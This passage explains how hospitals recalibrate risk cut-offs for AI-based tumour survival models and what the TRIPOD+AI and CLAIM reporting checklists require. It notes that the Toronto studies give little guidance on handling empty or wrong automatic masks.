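A hospital can reset a cut-off quickly by running the new software on recent patients and choosing the value that puts the same share of them at high risk as before. This needs no follow-up, but it assumes that the mix of patients hasn't changed. Choosing a cut-off by survival takes years of data. Either method corrects a general shift in the scores, but neither corrects the error in the score of a patient whose mask contains a scar.

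### What reporting guidelines require

Two checklists cover most studies of this kind. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, has 27 main items for studies of clinical prediction models, including those that use machine learning. Authors who follow it define every predictor, state how they measured it, describe their data quality checks, and explain how users should assess and handle poor or missing input data. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging updated in 2024, covers the images and masks more closely. Authors who follow it report who drew the reference annotations, their qualifications, and how much the annotators differed, and they analyse the cases in which the model failed.

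The Toronto publications list every false tumour, which few studies do. They are weaker on handling bad input. The survival model uses the automatic mask as an input, so a hospital would need to know what to do when the mask is empty or wrong. Alberb and colleagues mention quality control only as a future improvement.

Neither checklist specifically requires authors to run a survival model on both the reference and automatic masks of the same patients, or to count how many patients change risk group. The checklists are also rules for reporting a study, so following them doesn't make a model safe to use.
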